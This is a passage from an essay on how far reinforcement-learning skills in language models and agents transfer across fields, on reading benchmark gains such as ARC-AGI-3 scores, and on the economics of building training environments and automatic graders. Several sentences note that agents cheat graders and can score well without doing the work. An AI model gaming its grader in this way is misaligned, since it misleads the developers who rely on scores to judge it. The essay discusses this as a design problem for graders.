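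Skill sometimes fails to carry over even within one field. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models trained with GRPO improved on one set of programming problems but not on others. Methods that focused on learning from wrong answers transferred better, so the failure was partly due to the algorithm.

#### What a higher score may mean

Some apparent transfer is only a model learning to format its answers. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and then tested it on ordinary mathematics problems. Its score rose from 0.13 to 0.55 after supervised training and to 0.65 after RL. Much of the first rise came from learning the format that the grading program required, so only the last 0.10 is good evidence that RL improved the model's mathematical ability.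 Qwen's rise from 11.8 to 53.6 per cent on questions about a passage may have a similar explanation, because 11.8 is suspiciously low for a model of its size.

The benchmarks can also hide failure. On some of them, the training questions are so similar to the test questions that a model trained on the training questions scores almost as well as one trained on the test questions themselves. A high test score is then weak evidence that the model can handle harder questions, or familiar ones whose facts have changed.

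*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) casts doubt on the assumption that mathematical skill must come from mathematics training. RL on ordinary chat requests, with a learned network as the judge, improved mathematics and programming almost as much as RL on mathematics with an answer checker. In such cases RL probably draws out abilities learned in pretraining, and the training topic matters little. But better writing and conversation required a learned judge, and an answer checker soon stopped helping, whatever requests the model trained on.

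#### Agents that take many steps

Researchers have less evidence on models that act in an environment over many steps, although these are closer to what people mean by a general agent. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), training a model in one environment usually improved its performance in others, even when the available actions were different, though some models got worse. The models still performed far worse in the new environments than in the one they were trained in.

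*Gym-V* (2026) trained models on one category of visual task at a time and added up the resulting gains on the other categories. Training on general cognition tasks produced the highest total, 33.1 points, and training on geometry the lowest, 17.1. Skills transferred less often between games with many turns. Training on FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into a hole, made a model worse at the number puzzle 2048. The worst cases occurred because the model had learned a default strategy that worked in one game but was wrong in the other.

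*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that agents transfer better when trained in environments that are rich in information and require complex planning. A designer can look for these features without knowing which tasks the agent will face later.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that tests how well an agent handles unfamiliar situations. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game, while leading AI models scored below 1 per cent.

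By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard test setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup.

A test setup is the software that presents each game to the model and passes on its moves. The same model scored 29.7 points higher with the adapted version, so this software matters. Sceptics can count the difference as engineering that a truly general agent would not need. But the setup was adapted to a family of models rather than to a particular game, which makes the work much more reusable than a reward for stacking blocks. Claude also did well, at 79 per cent, without a setup of its own.

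It is not clear from the scores why the models improved so much in eight months. RL on a wide range of tasks may have taught them to explore and test ideas, as it taught AdA. Better pretraining may have contributed. Developers could also have built practice games by imitating the published benchmark. In that case, the result would be more like CoinRun's, where training on thousands of generated levels made new levels easy, than like transfer to an unknown kind of task. Separating these explanations would require comparing models trained with and without such games.

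### The new hand-work

Developers of language-model agents now write fewer reward terms and build more environments. An environment for office work, for example, needs realistic files, working software, a task, a way to check the result and a way to reset everything between attempts. The check has to accept every good solution and resist cheating.

Building environments has become an industry. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (September 2025) cited a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Suppliers included established data companies such as Surge and Mercor, and start-ups such as Mechanize, which offered engineers salaries of $500,000 to build environments. These figures show how much developers valued the work in 2025, but not what a single task cost.

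#### Writing the graders automatically

When a program can't check an answer by comparing it with the correct one, the grader often includes a rubric, which lists qualities and describes what earns full, partial or no credit. The Reward Engine system, which had language models write checks for office tasks, uses rubrics to judge quality and pass-or-fail tests for hard requirements. Each check must cite its evidence.

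When the system repairs a faulty check, it accepts the change only if the grader still judges correctly every test example it judged correctly before. But a requirement that none of the drafting models proposes will still be missing. Feng and colleagues also did not measure how often the examples were mislabeled.

No person writes the checks, but the system has to build a new grader for every task. It also uses many more model calls than just doing the task would, and Feng and colleagues don't compare the total costs. They have designed, but not tested, a further stage that would carry lessons from one family of tasks to the next, which might reduce the effort per task.

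#### Generating the environments

A generator spreads the cost of human work over many tasks. If it takes a fixed amount of labour F to build, and each task then needs a further amount m, the average for n tasks is

F / n + m

AdA's pool of 25 billion tasks came from combining 50,000 layouts with 500,000 games. If 20 people had spent five years building the generator, each working 2,000 hours a year, they would have put in 200,000 hours, or about 0.03 seconds per task.

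Combining parts also works for robots. RoboScape-R, which gets its rewards from a world model, learned from 80 scenes that combined 20 objects, 2 containers and 2 tables. Each scene had four tasks with 1,000 recordings of each, for a total of 320,000 recordings. A motion-planning program produced the movements, so nobody had to guide the robot by hand. Tang and colleagues still had to choose the objects and tasks and specify the points a successful movement should pass through.

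Programs can also take over the choice of what a model practises. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes a curriculum that estimates, during training, whether an update on one field's problems would also help with other fields, and favours the fields where it would. A curriculum based only on how fast a model is learning can spend too long on a field that doesn't help with the others.

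### Reward engineering under another name?

Sceptics say that environment builders do the same job as the people who once wrote shaped rewards, because they still decide what the agent should be able to do, find out how it cheats and repair the grader. The XLand agents' failures support this view, because they occurred where the designers had left something out. A company that wants an agent for insurance claims may still have to build a simulated insurance office, with claims, rules and a grader, before training.

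The opposing view is that the new work lasts longer and requires less knowledge of the solution. The designer of a block-stacking reward had to know that the arm should reach, grasp and lift, whereas the designer of an XLand goal only had to specify which objects should end up near each other. Environments also remain useful after the models trained in them are replaced. A shaped reward may stop working when the algorithm changes, but a set of programming tasks with sound tests can train one model after another. If an environment costs $100,000 and ten models use it, the cost is $10,000 per model, before maintenance.

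Both descriptions are accurate. Within a family of tasks, the human work per task has fallen almost to nothing, but the work per family has not clearly fallen and may have grown, because a convincing office is harder to simulate than a row of blocks. How much this limits a general agent depends on how many families it needs. XLand's agents needed a new family as soon as a task involved something their world lacked. Language models carry more skill over to new families because of pretraining, but the amount varies with the model, the training field and the target.

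Answers in mathematics and programming can be checked easily and reliably, and practice in one tends to help with the other. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, practice in these subjects did not reliably help with law, finance or medicine, where experts may disagree about what makes a good answer and grading requires rubrics or a learned judge. Developers who want better results in those fields may still have to build training environments for them, which are the hardest to grade and will give a model more chances to score well without doing the work.
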